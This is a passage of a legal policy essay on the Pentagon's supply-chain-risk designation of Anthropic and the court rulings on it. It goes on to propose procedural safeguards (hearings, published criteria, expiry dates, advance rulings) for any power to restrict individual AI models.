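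Hegseth's post banning all business with Anthropic went far beyond section 3252, which covers only certain sensitive systems. A military contractor reading the post would have concluded that it could not use Claude for any client. In court, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for clients other than the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website.

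#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic challenged the other designation, under section 4713 of Title 41, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought the company's "noble intentions" irrelevant, though it did not doubt them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

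The majority upheld the designation on little technical evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could alter a deployed model. The court also cited past refusals by Claude, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

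In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. In National Law Review's example, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk, because it can deny the government access. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also complains of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A law on dangerous models could create the same problem if it used a broad verb such as "enable" or "facilitate" without a threshold for the resulting harm.

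The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute before her. Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation and an unfair procedure, while the D.C. Circuit found that the dispute was about contract terms rather than speech and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

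#### The request for rehearing

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every contractor, ignored the statute's protections for notice and response, contradicted the court's own due process decisions, and overlooked evidence of retaliation.

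The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by the start of December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

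### Decisions before a hearing

A developer who hears about a restriction only after it takes effect may already have lost customers or funding. If officials have misunderstood the model, nobody has had a chance to correct them. Both EU and US law therefore provide a right to respond before a restriction takes effect, with exceptions for urgent cases.

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. It also gives them access to their file and requires the institution to state its reasons. These rights fill most of the gap left by Article 52 of the AI Act, which does not require a hearing before the Commission designates a smaller model. Article 94 of the Act also extends certain protections from EU product law to providers of general-purpose models. Those rules normally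 give a company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

US courts usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Fifth Amendment requires. They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that extra procedure.

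In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied due process to another Pentagon list, of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024 without warning or a hearing. In an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), the court reversed a ruling that had favoured the government. As Lin's order summarises the decision, the government must normally notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security risk. General references to national security do not excuse the government from these steps.

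Anthropic had none of this. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it received the formal determination under section 4713 on 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court. Lin thought an earlier exchange could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly, but that is hard to believe because Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

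Some cases are too urgent for advance notice, though. Lin's example is a suspected terrorist group, which could move its money if the government announced a freeze. Model weights already online raise a similar problem, so the regulator may have to act before hearing from the developer. If the laboratory has not yet published the model, the regulator can usually warn it privately and require it to delay release while it prepares a response. A company that runs a hosted cyber tool can also respond before a lasting restriction is imposed, unless attackers are already using the tool.

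### Singling out a disfavoured company

Any power to single out one company lets officials do so for bad reasons. They could restrict a critic's model and ignore a competitor's equally dangerous one. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Anthropic's cases show that courts can't reliably protect companies by examining officials' motives, which is the usual reply to this objection. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company in the announcements themselves, so the evidence of hostility was unusually strong, but the two courts still disagreed about whether hostility explained the decision. Officials who kept their reasons to themselves would be much harder to challenge.

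Requiring evidence that anyone could compare across companies would help more. If a law covered models that reached a set score on a test of exploit-writing, and three companies' models reached it, a regulator that restricted only one would have to explain why. Rozenshtein called the June licence order "standardless", and thought Congress should establish meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wanted to license frontier models. Officials would still have some discretion, because they would choose the test and, with limited staff, would have to decide which models to act on first. But a choice between models with published scores is easier to check than officials' judgement about which company to trust.

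The Pentagon's argument about trust could apply to almost any AI company. It relies on the opacity of large models, which is a reason for caution about all of them and so can't justify singling one out. Government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and "opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical equipment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised similar concerns at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

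### Secret evidence

A regulator might rely on secret evidence, such as intelligence about a weapons programme or a test whose details would help an attacker. The developer cannot rebut evidence it hasn't seen, and a judge who hears only the government's account may not notice what it leaves out.

Courts have partly solved the problem of secret evidence. US judges can review classified material privately, but the government must generally disclose the unclassified part. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in 2014 to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to sell its wind farms near a navy site. In the second *Kadi* appeal (2013), which concerned a terrorism sanction, the EU Court of Justice held that judges must be able to check whether at least one reason sufficient to justify the sanction has factual support. If the authority withholds evidence even from the court,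 the judges decide without it.

For many dangerous models, secrecy should be less of an obstacle than in terrorism cases. The developer already has the model and could often run the regulator's test itself, so showing the developer the result privately reveals much less than publishing it. Disclosing intelligence about who wants the model could expose a source, but a regulator could avoid relying on such intelligence by basing the designation on what the model can do.

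Secrecy can also be a weak excuse for poor procedure. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit disclosure in some circumstances, but the Pentagon eventually filed the entire record of its decision on the California court's public docket. It could have shown Anthropic those documents in February or March without any obvious harm.

### Effects on useful research

Scientists may avoid a subject if they cannot predict whether officials will let them publish. The public would then miss out on vaccines or security tools without anyone knowing. Small university groups might give up first, since a large company can pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty.

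Hopkins replies that the EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements only to the most powerful models and exempts academic research. That is a reasonable defence of her own proposal, but a weaker one for a power over small models. A designation based on capability could cover an inexpensive university model, and a research exemption that included open publication would exclude some of the models the power was meant for.

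There is no good measurement of how much research such a power would deter. The effect probably depends more on how the regulator treats harmless models than on how many models it designates. Screening may flag many more harmless models than dangerous ones, so it matters how long a flag delays publication. Most research groups will put up with a few weeks of questions, but some will sensibly choose another subject if the delay can last a year. Some deterrence is intended, since the power would achieve little if developers never reconsidered a dangerous project.

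### Fixed thresholds and general guidance

Fixed thresholds avoid much of this uncertainty, but they draw the opposite complaint, that they are too rigid. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations presents systemic risk, but not one trained with 0.99 × 10^25, although the difference in compute is almost no guide to how dangerous they are. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold, or distil a small model from a large one.

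Courts tend to tolerate arbitrary thresholds, as the EU's General Court did in Amazon's case. A bigger practical problem is that companies can design around a threshold, and a designation power is a sensible response. The Digital Markets Act combines such a power with numerical thresholds and forbids companies to split up their services to stay below them.

Hopkins would rather have the Commission publish general guidance on biological models, partly because model-by-model decisions could come to resemble judge-made law. She is right about models that regulators already understand. If officials know they want to cover models trained on viruses that infect humans, they should announce it, so that every developer can plan and no company can complain of being singled out.

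Guidance works less well for unexpected kinds of model, because regulators have to describe the dangerous class before they have seen it. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the US Supreme Court let agencies develop policy through individual cases, partly because they cannot foresee every problem. When a regulator first designates an unfamiliar kind of model, it could give reasons detailed enough for other developers to apply to their own models. After two or three similar cases, it should turn those reasons into general guidance.

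### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Six safeguards would answer most of these objections. Some take a lot of work, but most of that work can happen before an emergency or after the first order.

| Safeguard | Objections it mainly answers | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Unpredictability, excessive delegation, favouritism | Months of work before the first case, but little delay in each case |
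| Written reasons | Arbitrary decisions, weak court review | Hours for a short statement, weeks for a full one |
| Short interim order | Lasting restrictions without a hearing | None at the start, but officials must finish the case before it lapses |
| Prompt review | Late hearings, secret evidence | None if the order stays in force during the review |
| Expiry | Restrictions based on old evidence | Repeated work, and a gap in protection if officials miss the date |
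| Advance rulings on request | Uncertainty, deterred research | Staff time, and a wait for the developer |

Suppose a regulator learns on a Monday that a laboratory plans to publish a dangerous protein model on Friday. If the criteria already exist, the regulator can privately order the laboratory to wait and give a page of reasons the same day. Without delaying that order, it could share its main evidence within three days and hold a hearing within two weeks, before an official who took no part in the original decision. The order would lapse after 45 days, the limit for provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act, unless the regulator had issued a full decision, which could last a year.

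Ordinary court review would be too slow for a 45-day order. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days to rule, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. A law could instead give judges a week or two to decide provisionally whether the regulator had enough evidence, and leave harder legal questions for later.

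Published criteria are the safeguard most likely to interfere with a designation power, because the power exists partly for dangers that nobody predicted. Legislators can reduce this conflict by describing harms and levels of evidence instead of types of model. For example, the criterion "substantially helps a user make a virus more transmissible" would cover a design method nobody has invented yet, whereas "protein language model" might not. However, developers would find the harm-based criterion harder to apply.

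Advance rulings would make a catch-all clause more predictable. US export regulations already let companies ask for a formal classification, with a nominal deadline of 14 days, or an advisory opinion, with a deadline of 30. A laboratory could similarly describe its model and release plans and ask whether the regulator would object. The answer should bind the regulator only for the model described and for a limited time, since further training or a new companion tool could change the risk. The regulator would also learn from these requests about small models it might otherwise miss, though a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to ask.
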